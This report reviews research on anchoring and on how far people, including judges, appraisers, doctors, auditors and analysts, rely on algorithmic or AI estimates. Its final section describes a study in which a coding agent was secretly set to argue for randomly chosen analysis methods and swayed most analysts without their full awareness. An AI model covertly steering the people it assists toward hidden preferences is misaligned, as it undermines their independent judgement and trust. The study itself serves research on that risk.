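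The office can also learn from disagreements without knowing any outcomes. If both estimates are unbiased, the average squared gap between them equals the denominator of the formula. Suppose an engineer believes that they and the AI are each typically off by £5 million, but their estimates typically differ by £20 million. At least one of them must be far less accurate than the engineer thinks, because two typical errors of £5 million can't produce a typical gap above £10 million.

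Another option is to have the AI estimate the costs of finished projects and compare its estimates with the known costs. This can make the AI look more accurate than it is, because a language model's training data may include information about those projects. Recent projects whose costs haven't been published make a fairer test.

### When the expert knows something the AI does not

Suppose the engineer knows that the contractor must move a gas main, at a cost of £6 million, and nobody told the AI. The engineer's estimate is £50 million with this cost, and the AI's is £40 million without it. Giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.8 produces £42 million, which leaves out most of the cost of moving the main. If the engineer adds the £6 million to the AI's estimate before applying the same weight, the result is £46.8 million.

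People may not make this correction unprompted. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that they tend to give the algorithm the same weight in every case, whether or not they have valuable information that it lacks. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* suggests asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it did not use, rather than asking for their own forecast. The paper proves, for simplified models, that this makes predictions more accurate when human judgments contain random error. This is probably because a fresh forecast includes the engineer's errors about steel, labour and everything else, while the adjustment includes only their error about the gas main.

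The engineer risks counting the same cost twice. If an AI learned from the final costs of past bridges, its estimate may already include the cost of an average amount of trouble with buried pipes. If so, the engineer should add only the excess over that average.

### Following an AI described as accurate

The weight an expert should give the AI's estimate depends on how accurate the AI really is, but the expert may know only what someone has told them about its accuracy. This difference is central to the experiment that Collins disputes, which comes from *Deciding Fast and Slow* by Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020; published in a journal in 2022).

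In the first of two experiments, 47 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk predicted whether students would pass or fail a class from ten facts, such as past failures and absences. They practised on 15 students, and after each answer they saw the correct result and the prediction of a simple statistical model. The researchers told them the model was 85 per cent accurate and chose practice cases to match. It was actually 70.8 per cent accurate on the data used to build it and 66.5 per cent on new students. In the main task, the workers saw the model's predictions for 36 students. The researchers had reversed eight correct predictions, so only 58.3 per cent of those shown were right.

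The workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. They rejected the reversed predictions 48 per cent of the time with 10 seconds and 67 per cent of the time with 25 seconds. The researchers concluded that extra time helps people adjust away from an anchor. The evidence is weak because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of each extra second ran from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points. Collins also notes that the researchers had not preregistered the analysis.

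The second experiment, with 479 workers, gives weaker evidence that more time reduces anchoring. The model lacked three of the ten facts. When it was wrong and had low confidence, unaided workers were right 61.8 per cent of the time. Workers who saw its prediction were right 36.4 per cent of the time with 18 seconds and 37.5 per cent with 25. Those who had 25 seconds and saw that the model's confidence was low were right 43.8 per cent of the time. Over all the trials, every group, including the unaided one, was right between 61 and 62 per cent of the time.

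Some arithmetic supports Collins's objection that the workers had good reason to follow the model. Suppose a worker who is right 62 per cent of the time disagrees with the model, and their errors are independent. If the model is right 85 per cent of the time, it will be right in about 78 per cent of the disagreements, so the worker should defer to it. If the model is right 60 per cent of the time, it will be right in about 48 per cent of them, and deferring does not help.

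Rastogi and colleagues describe the overstated accuracy in their design as realistic, because a model can do worse on new cases than on the cases its developers used. An office that buys an AI because of its advertised accuracy is in the same position as the workers in the study. The workers reasoned sensibly but still over-relied on the model, as this report uses the term, because the justified weight depends on the model's actual accuracy. The remedy is to give people a correct accuracy figure for their own kind of case.

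A second reply is that everyone was told the model was 85 per cent accurate, so that claim alone can't explain why workers with more time rejected more of the reversed predictions. But a perfectly rational worker would also overrule the model more often after having time to read the facts. As Collins says, disagreement rates therefore can't separate anchoring from rational use of the model. The tasks also had only two possible answers, so nobody could move part of the way towards the model's answer. A better test would ask for numerical estimates, tell people the AI's true accuracy, and compare the weight they give its estimates with the justified weight.

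### People adjusting a model's forecasts

In the first study in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people predicted the percentile scores of 20 high school students on a mathematics test. The researchers truthfully told the participants that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Collins reanalysed the 2018 journal version of this paper.

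Some participants had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own, and 32 per cent chose the model. When participants could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it. In a second study, with 816 people, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. 71 per cent chose the model when the limit was 10 percentiles and 68 per cent when it was 2, compared with 47 per cent when no adjustment was allowed.

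Another group in the first study saw the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked. Their answers were 8.2 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for people who didn't see the forecasts, so seeing them closed about 56 per cent of the gap. Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that these participants had anchored on the model, and that this improved their accuracy by preventing very large errors. The participants were students and other volunteers in a university laboratory, and professional forecasters with strong opinions may behave differently.

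### What happens when people and AI work together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 370 effect sizes from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54).

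A fixed, moderate weight on advice would produce this pattern. Suppose people always give the AI a weight of 0.37, the average that Bailey and colleagues found for advice with a neutral description. If the expert's typical error is 20 and the AI's is 10, the final estimates have a typical error of 13.1, which is better than the expert's but worse than the AI's. If the expert's typical error is 10 and the AI's is 20, the final estimates have a typical error of 9.7, slightly better than the expert's. The losses in the meta-analysis may therefore come partly from underreliance on good AI systems.

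Vaccaro and colleagues suggest instead that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In one example that fits this, people classifying photographs of birds were right 81 per cent of the time on their own, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. No fixed rule about whom to follow in a disagreement could do better than 81 per cent, so these people must have chosen well from case to case. About 85 per cent of the effect sizes came from choices between set options, to which the formula for numerical estimates applies only by analogy.

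The AI systems in that review were mostly older than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Their release of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The studies also had to pass peer review first, so many probably tested models that newer ones have since replaced.

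Two other results from 2026 suggest that people still reject a lot of good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants worked with an AI that was right in 75 per cent of cases. They overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7 per cent, so they were right in at most 63.9 per cent. More detailed displays changed how often they followed the AI but did not make them better at spotting its mistakes. In the forecasting experiment of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, participants gave an enterprise's recommendation an average weight of 0.38, close to the figure for advice in general.

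Averaging can also be a mistake when the AI is much more accurate than the expert. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which people and language models ranked new business ventures by their prospects. Combining the best human's ranking with that of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted the actual outcomes less accurately than the model's ranking alone. Averaging two numerical estimates is likewise less accurate than using the better one alone when the errors are independent and one forecaster's typical error is more than about 1.7 times the other's.

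## Judges and property valuers shown arbitrary or irrelevant numbers

An arbitrary anchor deserves no weight, so it can be used to test clearly whether expertise protects people from anchoring. If it does, professionals who see an irrelevant number before making a judgment in their own field should give the same answers as colleagues who never saw it. Most researchers who have run this test studied judges and lawyers, who have to turn the facts of a case into months or dollars. A few studied people who value property.

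### Random sentencing demands

The best-known experiments appear in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack. In them, German legal professionals read a realistic case file, took the role of the judge and chose a sentence. The files left room for wide disagreement. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), a review of this research, reports that experienced judges who read the same shoplifting file gave anything from an acquittal to fifteen months.

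In the first study, a journalist with no official role in a rape case asked some participants whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year, and asked others the same question about three years. Those who heard the higher number gave longer sentences. But a journalist might have learned something about the case, so participants could have taken the question as a hint.

The second study removed that possibility. The participants were practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience, recruited at a professional conference. They read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, then saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation. The instructions said the demand was random and reflected no legal expertise. The participants rated the demand too low, too high or just right, and then passed sentence. Their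 sentences ranged from acquittal to twelve months on probation and were longer on average after the nine-month demand.

Some of the earlier participants may not have believed that the number was random, so in the third study participants threw dice themselves and wrote the result into the questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to give three or nine. Afterwards, 79 per cent said the number was irrelevant to their decision, but those who had thrown a nine still gave longer sentences than those who had thrown a three.

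The participants in the dice study were junior lawyers with their first experience of criminal cases, not sitting judges. Later accounts often call them judges, including *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015). The difference matters because the study that most convincingly showed participants that the number was random used the least experienced participants. The study with experienced judges also included prosecutors, and it relied on a written assurance of randomness that participants could have doubted.

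An earlier experiment by Englich and Mussweiler is more useful for estimating the size of the effect. *Anchoring effect* reports that trial judges with an average of more than fifteen years' experience considered a demand for a sentence of either 12 or 34 months from a computer science student who played the prosecutor. The judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, which is an anchoring index of about 8 / 22, or 0.36, the same as for the wheel of fortune. The student's demand was not quite arbitrary, since a layperson's view of how serious a crime is may deserve some weight, but a weight of a third is hard to justify.

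The fourth study in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* examined the cause of anchoring. Arguments against the defendant came to mind more easily after a high sentencing demand than after a low one, as the selective accessibility account predicts.

*Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) describes two findings from Englich's own research that weaken the case that any number will influence a lawyer's judgment. In an experiment that Andreas Glöckner and Englich published in 2015, relevant demands from the prosecution or defence had an effect, but clearly irrelevant numbers had none. Englich had also found in 2005 that anchoring can disappear if nobody asks the participants to evaluate the number first. In that research, the number came from a courtroom spectator who shouted "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!" A real judge can ignore a heckler, but participants in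 most of these studies had to say whether the number was too high or too low before they could go on. The dice study therefore probably overstates how much a stray number affects a sentence when nobody draws attention to it.

### Numbers that judges are supposed to ignore

Since around the 1990s, law professors Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski and federal magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich have run experiments on judges at conferences in the United States.

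*Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001) reports the first of these, with 167 federal magistrate judges, who decide some civil cases in the federal trial courts.

The judges read about a plaintiff who had been badly injured by a company's delivery truck. The company admitted liability, so the judges only had to decide the damages. Half of them simply set the amount. The other half first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case, in which the company claimed that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The motion had no merit, and virtually all of these judges denied it. They then awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among the judges who had not seen the motion. Ruling on the motion therefore lowered the average award by 29 per cent and moved it about 31 per cent of the way towards $75,000.

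Rachlinski and colleagues summarise three later experiments in which the judges had good reason to disregard a number:

- Judges who learned during settlement talks that the plaintiff would accept $175,000 awarded less than judges who heard no figure, and judges who learned that the plaintiff wanted at least $10 million awarded more. The materials reminded all of them that the rules of evidence forbid using such offers.
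- Bankruptcy judges had to set a new interest rate on a trucker's loan. Those who knew that the original rate was 21 per cent set a higher one, despite a reminder that the Supreme Court had called the original rate irrelevant.
- Administrative law judges set damages for the mental anguish of a woman whose employer had wrongly dismissed her. She mentioned a similar case on a television court show. If she gave no figure, the median award was $6,250. If she said that the plaintiff on television had received $415,300, it was $50,000.

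The judges in the television case moved half of the way from $6,250 to $415,300 on a logarithmic scale, and the award was eight times as large. Measured in dollars, they moved only 11 per cent of the way, so the effect looks smaller.

Rachlinski and colleagues point out that these numbers may have carried some information. A motion to dismiss may indicate that the defendant thinks the injury is minor. A settlement offer is real evidence of what a claim is worth, even though the law excludes it, and a lender who charges 21 per cent presumably considered the loan risky. A judge who moved towards such a number broke a legal rule, but may have come closer to the true value of the claim. The experiments therefore establish that judges struggle to disregard a number when instructed to, but not that they respond to numbers that carry no information.

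Legal Cheek's *How to hack a judge’s brain with science* describes an experiment in which municipal judges from Ohio, Texas and Canada fined a nightclub for breaking noise rules. The facts were identical, but the club was called "Club 58" for some judges and "Club 11,866" for others. Judges who read the second name imposed much higher fines on average. The participants were judges rather than junior lawyers, and a club's name, unlike the dice, gave them no reason to find the exercise strange. However, Legal Cheek gives no amounts, and Schley and Weingarten found that such incidental anchors usually have little or no effect, so a news report is not enough to establish this result.

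Rachlinski and colleagues also ran four new studies with more than six hundred trial judges in three countries. In one, judges saw no number, but they gave shorter sentences when the form asked for months rather than years, presumably because 24 months seems longer than 2 years. In another, the order in which judges sentenced two defendants changed the sentences. Judges who learned of a legal cap on damages awarded more than judges who did not, although caps are meant to limit awards.

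Outside the laboratory, anchoring is hard to distinguish from sound judgment. Lawyers ask for more when the injury is worse, so awards would follow demands even if judges never looked at the demands. A study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, cited by Rachlinski and colleagues, avoids this problem. Court staff in Maryland had made mistakes on the forms that produce recommended sentences, and the judges' sentences followed the mistaken recommendations. These mistakes had little to do with the crimes, so they work much like the random offset described earlier. But the judges had reason to trust the forms, so they may have reasoned sensibly from wrong numbers, like the workers whom Rastogi and colleagues misinformed about their model.

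### Prosecution and defence demands together

Courts usually hear two recommended sentences, one from each side. In Germany the prosecution speaks first, and Englich argued that this disadvantages the defence, because the prosecutor's demand raises both the defence lawyer's recommendation and the judge's sentence.

Imhoff and Nickolaus tested the effect of the order of sentencing demands in a preregistered experiment with 475 advanced law students. The students read a detailed file about a man who had killed his partner's lover with a blow from a bottle. German law allows between one and ten years for manslaughter, and up to fifteen in severe cases, so all the demands were plausible. The researchers did not ask the students to evaluate the demands before passing sentence. All figures below are in months.

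| Prosecution demand | Defence demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Each extra month in the prosecution's demand added about 0.29 months to the sentence, and each extra month in the defence's added about 0.37. The order of the demands made no difference. A defence lawyer can therefore offset a high demand with a low one, even when speaking second. The experiment does not settle Englich's other worry, that the prosecution's demand influences the defence's, because the researchers fixed the defence's demand in advance.

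The sentences also varied more when the demands were far apart. With the prosecution first, their standard deviation was 14 months when the demands were 30 months apart and 31 months when the demands were 126 months apart, although the two demands averaged 90 months in both cases. Imhoff and Nickolaus concluded that some students had followed the prosecution and others the defence. The variation could also have grown if every student compromised, but at different points between the demands. If one student went 30 per cent of the way from the defence's demand to the prosecution's and another went 70 per cent, their sentences would be 12 months apart in the first case and 50 months apart in the second. Under either explanation, a defendant's sentence depends more on who decides it when the demands are far apart.

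All of this could be rational, because both demands come from lawyers who know the case. Imhoff and Nickolaus say that judges may reasonably treat the demands as evidence, and the students could not know that the researchers had assigned them at random.

### Listing prices and earlier valuations

The research on property has the same uncertainty. In an experiment on estate agents and amateurs published in 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale varied a house's listing price, the price the seller advertises. According to Rachlinski and colleagues, these meaningless variations heavily influenced the agents' estimates of its sale price. Englich counts the experiment among those in which professional experience did not reduce anchoring.

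Only someone who knew that the researchers had made up the variations would know they were meaningless. Rachlinski and colleagues give the sticker price of a new car as an example of a sensible anchor, because buyers know they will pay somewhat less than that. A listing price is similarly informative, since the seller knows about problems such as damp and improvements such as a new boiler, and has probably asked another agent what nearby houses sold for. The listing price can also affect the sale price directly, because opening offers influence the prices that people finally agree on, so an agent predicting the sale price has good reason to consider it.

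The weight a listing price deserves depends on how accurate listing prices are in that market. Suppose an agent's estimates are typically off by £20,000 and listing prices, after the usual discount, by £40,000, with independent errors. The justified weight on the discounted listing price is then 20² / (20² + 40²), or 0.2. An agent who thinks a house will sell for £300,000 and sees a discounted listing price of £350,000 should move to £310,000. If the agent moves to £320,000 instead, only £10,000 of the £20,000 movement is overreliance. An experiment that randomises the listing price measures the total movement and cannot separate the overreliance from the justified adjustment.

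Julian Diaz, a real estate researcher, did not expect appraisers' professional experience to make them less susceptible to anchoring. *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates* (Diaz, 1997) asked apprentice and expert appraisers to value a vacant piece of industrial land. Some of them first saw an anonymous expert's valuation of the land. Their valuations differed from the others' in the direction expected from anchoring, but not significantly. Diaz concluded that anchoring may be subtler than people generally believe.

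This is weak evidence that appraisers resist anchors. If seeing the earlier value moved valuations by half a standard deviation, a study with twenty appraisers in each group would find a significant difference only about a third of the time. A study could also miss the effect if the earlier value was close to what appraisers would have said unprompted. If it was only 10 per cent higher and they gave it a weight of 0.3, their valuations would rise by 3 per cent, which ordinary disagreement between appraisers could easily hide.

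Another expert's valuation of the same land is among the most informative numbers an appraiser can see, so resisting it would not have improved accuracy. If the two appraisers are equally accurate, the justified weight on the other's valuation is 0.5. Appraisers may still have reason to ignore each other, because if each valuation relies on the one before, a series of them will lag behind the market, a problem known as appraisal smoothing. A client who pays for a second opinion may also prefer an independent one and average the two later.

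### What expertise does and does not protect against

Anchoring in legal decisions is about as strong as anchoring elsewhere. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combined 93 effect sizes from 29 studies with 8,549 participants. The average difference between people who saw a high anchor and people who saw a low one was 0.91 standard deviations, close to the 0.825 that Schley and Weingarten found across all fields. The average difference between people who saw an anchor and people who saw none was 0.58, smaller partly because only one of the two groups saw an anchor. Bystranowski and colleagues found some signs of publication bias, so the true averages may be lower.

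Most of these studies used laypeople as mock jurors. Bystranowski and colleagues give good reasons why professionals might do better. Professionals know which facts matter, are trained to reason deliberately, and remember other cases that supply competing numbers. The meta-analysis found preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the anchor's relevance influence the size of the effect. But few researchers have given the same case to professionals and laypeople, so the comparison is mostly between studies that used different cases.

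That gap also weakens the opposite claim, that expertise makes no difference. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack reported that neither expertise nor experience reduced the effect in their studies. But detecting such a reduction takes far more participants than detecting the average anchoring effect, about nine times as many if experts are half as susceptible as novices. Studies of a few dozen lawyers could easily miss it. Bystranowski and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis of negotiation experiments in which the effect was smaller among professional negotiators, but again not significantly so.

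Other research suggests that knowledge helps. Rachlinski and colleagues cite experiments in which it reduced anchoring without eliminating it, and the metastudy with 1,968 participants found weaker effects among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the question. The two sets of findings are compatible if people are protected by knowing roughly what the answer is, rather than by long experience in the field. Someone who knows that a river is 1,200 km long doesn't need an anchor to estimate its length. A judge with thirty years' experience can't have that kind of knowledge about a sentence, because no one ever tells judges what the correct sentence was. An engineer who sees the final cost of every bridge is better placed to estimate the next one, but only if it is like the ones already built.

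Professional knowledge let people recognise a bad number but did not stop it from influencing their answers. The magistrate judges saw that the motion was baseless, and most of the junior lawyers knew that their dice were irrelevant. Asking experts whether a number influenced them is therefore a poor check. Englich reports that defence lawyers seemed unaware of the prosecutor's influence on their own recommendations, and that the main difference between experienced judges and junior lawyers was that the judges were much more certain of their sentences, which were just as biased. Giving more weight to an office's most confident experts will therefore not filter out anchoring.

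## Professionals shown estimates from an algorithm or AI

With the dice, the less a lawyer's judgment moved toward the number rolled, the better. An AI's estimate usually deserves some weight, so moving less toward it is not always better. Suppose three engineers each estimate the cost of two bridges, both of which turn out to cost £40 million. On the first bridge, all three start at £60 million and see an AI estimate of £42 million. On the second, they start at £42 million and see an AI estimate of £80 million.

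| Engineer | Weight on the AI, first bridge | Weight on the AI, second bridge | Average error (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.0 |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20.0 |
| Carla | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

Anna resists the AI and Carla uses it well, but a researcher who tested them only on the second bridge, where the AI was badly wrong, could not tell them apart. If the researcher used only the first bridge, Ben would look as good as Carla. So whether expertise seems to help depends on how good the AI's advice was, which varies greatly between the experiments on professionals.

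### Forecasts by national security professionals

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that members of the public usually relied more on advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds. They moved their guesses 45 per cent of the way towards it if the label credited an algorithm, and 30 per cent if it credited other people.

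The fourth experiment compared 301 online workers with 70 national security professionals, most of them employees or contractors of the US government. Everyone guessed the weight of the person in the photograph and gave probabilities for three events. They then saw advice labelled as either algorithmic or human and could revise their answers. For the three forecasts, the advice under both labels was the average forecast from an online tournament, so the "algorithm" had only averaged people's answers. No AI system produced the advice, so the experiment tested reactions to the label.

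The professionals gave the advice a weight below 0.3, which was 0.60 standard deviations lower than the weight the public gave it. The public gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, but the professionals discounted the advice heavily whichever label it had.

Logg and her co-authors concluded that this made the professionals less accurate. They scored each forecast with the Brier score, which adds the squared error in the probability that the event happens to the squared error in the probability that it doesn't. Scores range from 0, for a perfect forecast, to 2. The two groups were about equally accurate when the estimates were labeled as coming from people, but the public was more accurate when the estimates were labeled as coming from an algorithm.

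The advice itself was not very accurate, however:

| Event | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| A North American or EU government, or the EU itself, imposes sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes, on 29 December | 1.55 |
| The UK formally starts to leave the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes, in March | 0.42 |

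The advice scored 0.68 on average, worse than the 0.50 someone would have scored by answering 50 per cent to every question. Following it improved accuracy only for people whose own forecasts were worse than the advice on certain questions, such as those who expected Tesla to reach its target. If the sanctions had come a week later, the advice would have averaged 0.18, and ignoring it would have appeared to reduce accuracy far more. Three events are too few to establish how much accuracy the professionals lost by ignoring the advice, no matter how many people made forecasts.

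Two other results support the conclusion that the professionals moved too little. The photographed person weighed 164 pounds, so almost any reluctance to move towards 163 increased the error on that question. The public's advantage also appeared only when the same numbers were labelled as coming from an algorithm, which made the public move further, but the statistical evidence for that pattern is modest (*p* = 0.042).

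Whether expertise caused the resistance is less clear. The professionals rated how often they made forecasts at work at 3.7 on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), compared with 2.3 for the public. The professionals were also seven years older on average, and 67 of the 70 were men. Logg and colleagues mention an earlier study in which experienced attorneys gave advice less weight than law students did when estimating verdicts, so the pattern may not be limited to national security.

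The public relied more on algorithmic advice, but perhaps still too little. In a further experiment, Logg and her co-authors told some of the 671 participants that their advice came from an algorithm drawing on 314 people's estimates, and told the others that it came from one randomly chosen person. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34, when a weight close to 1 was justified, and the single person's advice a weight of 0.24, when 0.5 was justified. They therefore relied more on the algorithm than on the person, but fell further short of the justified weight.

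### Doctors and auditors

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (2022), by Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, tested how general practitioners used a validated cancer risk calculator. The doctors read realistic descriptions of patients, estimated each patient's risk of cancer, saw the calculator's estimate and could then revise their own. On average, they gave the two estimates equal weight. They kept their initial estimate 29 per cent of the time and adopted the calculator's figure 27 per cent of the time, so in the remaining cases they moved about halfway towards it on average.

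The researchers told half of the doctors how the calculator had been developed and how accurate it was, but this did not change how far they moved their estimates. A calculator built on the records of many patients is probably better than a doctor at estimating a probability from a set of symptoms. If so, the doctors still moved too little on average. A doctor with a real patient may notice things that the calculator doesn't use, but written cases remove most of that advantage.

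Auditors often check an estimate by a company's managers, such as the value of an asset, against evidence produced by the audit firm. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, in *Man Versus Machine* (2022), gave auditors evidence that contradicted the managers' estimate. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist, especially if the managers had used relatively objective inputs.

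Suppose the managers value an asset at £50 million and the firm's evidence points to £40 million. An auditor who would cut the value by £5 million if that evidence came from a specialist might cut it by only £3 million if it came from an AI. The auditor would be relying less on the AI but staying closer to the estimate of the managers, who may benefit from a high valuation. Low reliance on an AI therefore doesn't make a judgment independent if the expert has already seen another estimate that can act as an anchor.

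### West Point cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found a clearer benefit from training, though participants made a choice instead of estimating a number. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, decided whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. In most trials they then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

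Across all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, and the public 9.0 per cent. When the researchers analysed only the trials with wrong AI advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Neither practice scores nor background in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice, so it is unclear what part of the cadets' training protected them.

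The cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the easier trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the two groups distrusted good advice about equally, but the figures seem to include trials in which the AI merely repeated the participant's own answer. The cadets completed about 1,180 easier trials, and an AI gave the advice in roughly 44 per cent of all their trials. If that share also held for the easier trials, about 520 of them had AI advice, which is almost exactly the 516 in the analysis. A cadet who first answered correctly and then received the same answer from the AI would therefore count as having rejected correct advice, so these percentages are a poor measure of distrust.

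Resisting the AI was also the right policy in this experiment, because its recommendation was equally likely to be right or wrong. The participants did not know this, and some of the recommendations came with a statement that the system or analyst had been extensively tested. The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials after that statement and in 4.6 per cent when the adviser was described as still being tested. The researchers regard this difference as well-calibrated trust, which it might be with a real system, but the "tested" advisers in this experiment were no more accurate than the others.

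The cadets were better at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong, in a task where they could check the advice against visible features. It is unclear whether they would also make better use of an accurate AI. The groups also differed in other ways. In practice rounds without a time limit, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public only 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The cadets were also surveyed three years later, so they had more time to become familiar with AI tools.

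### Risk scores in court

Some American courts give judges a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo tested the effect of such scores on online workers, rather than judges, in *The Effects of Mixing Machine Learning and Human Judgment* (2019). They found that the scores acted as anchors, and people judged a defendant to be riskier after seeing a higher score. The experiment shows that the score can cause this shift, but not whether a judge's professional experience would reduce it.

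Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied real judges in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, using more than 50,000 criminal convictions in Virginia. The risk scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter sentences to those with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell as a result, and the judges seemed to use the scores less as time went on.

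This is strong evidence that scores affect sentences, but it does not prove anchoring in the sense of unjustified influence. A judge who wants to imprison dangerous people and spare others has good reason to consider a prediction of reoffending. Virginia also used the score to recommend alternatives to prison for some low-risk offenders, so a judge might follow the recommendation without being influenced by the number. To isolate unjustified influence, a researcher would need something like the mistakes on Maryland's sentencing forms, which changed the figure by chance without changing the facts of the case.

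Virginia's judges also showed leniency to young defendants, who tend to have high risk scores. This counts as underreliance if the only aim is to predict reoffending. But many judges think young people are less to blame for their crimes, and a risk score does not measure blame. The formula for the justified weight applies only when the expert and the machine estimate the same quantity. A sentence depends on more than predicted risk, so a judge can accept the score completely and still depart from the sentence it seems to imply.

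### Analysts working with a biased AI agent

AI influenced professionals most strongly in an experiment where it gave them arguments about methods. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic published the experiment as *Who's Aligned to Whom?* on 27 October 2026. They recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. According to Mediafax's Romanian news report *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and 11 chose to work without AI.

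The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand a farm advisory programme. They made four choices, each between two defensible methods. The researchers had secretly set each agent to favour a randomly chosen method in each pair. The agent had to argue for that method without misrepresenting the data, and to concede if the evidence went against it.

The analysts chose the favoured method 86 per cent of the time, when about 50 per cent would be expected without any influence. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian report, gives the rate for each choice:

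| Choice | Analysts who chose the favoured method |
|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | 92% |
| How to weight the data | 90% |
| How to compare results | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | 81% |

On average, analysts chose a given method about 86 per cent of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14 per cent when the agent favoured the alternative, so the coin toss changed the probability of choosing that method by about 72 percentage points.

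Some analysts stated a preference before the agent argued its case. They reversed it 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed and 6 per cent of the time when it agreed. The 6 per cent shows how often analysts change their minds anyway, which the pathology experiment could not measure. Because the agent agreed or disagreed at random, most of the 54-point difference must come from the agent.

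The analysts did not fully notice this influence. Mediafax reports that 77 per cent of them reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent explicitly credited the AI. Of those who answered a closing questionnaire, 52 per cent considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, although the agent had influenced them about as much as the others. The Transmitter reports that most estate agents in Northcraft and Neale's experiment similarly denied that the listing price had influenced them, while students who were just as strongly anchored admitted it.

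The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it leaned towards expansion, 54 per cent of the analysts recommended expanding the programme, compared with 36 per cent when it leaned the other way. With about 25 analysts in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this 18-point difference is roughly −9 to 45. The researchers also tested a broader measure that included the option of extending the programme for a further period. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian report, gives one-tailed *p*-values of 0.037 without adjustment and 0.069 in the main model, which adjusted for the analysts' characteristics. One-tailed tests count only effects in the predicted direction, which makes significance easier to reach. The evidence that the agent changed the final advice is therefore weak.

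By then the analysts had calculated how much the programme raised productivity, and the cooperative had set a threshold of 3 to 4 per cent. Comparing the two left less room for argument than choosing the method had.

Both methods were reasonable, so no single choice shows that an analyst over-relied on the AI. As TecnoAndroid points out, following a sound argument does not mean giving up one's own judgment. But most of the analysts would have chosen the other method if the coin had landed the other way. They heard a good case for one method and apparently gave the alternative little thought.

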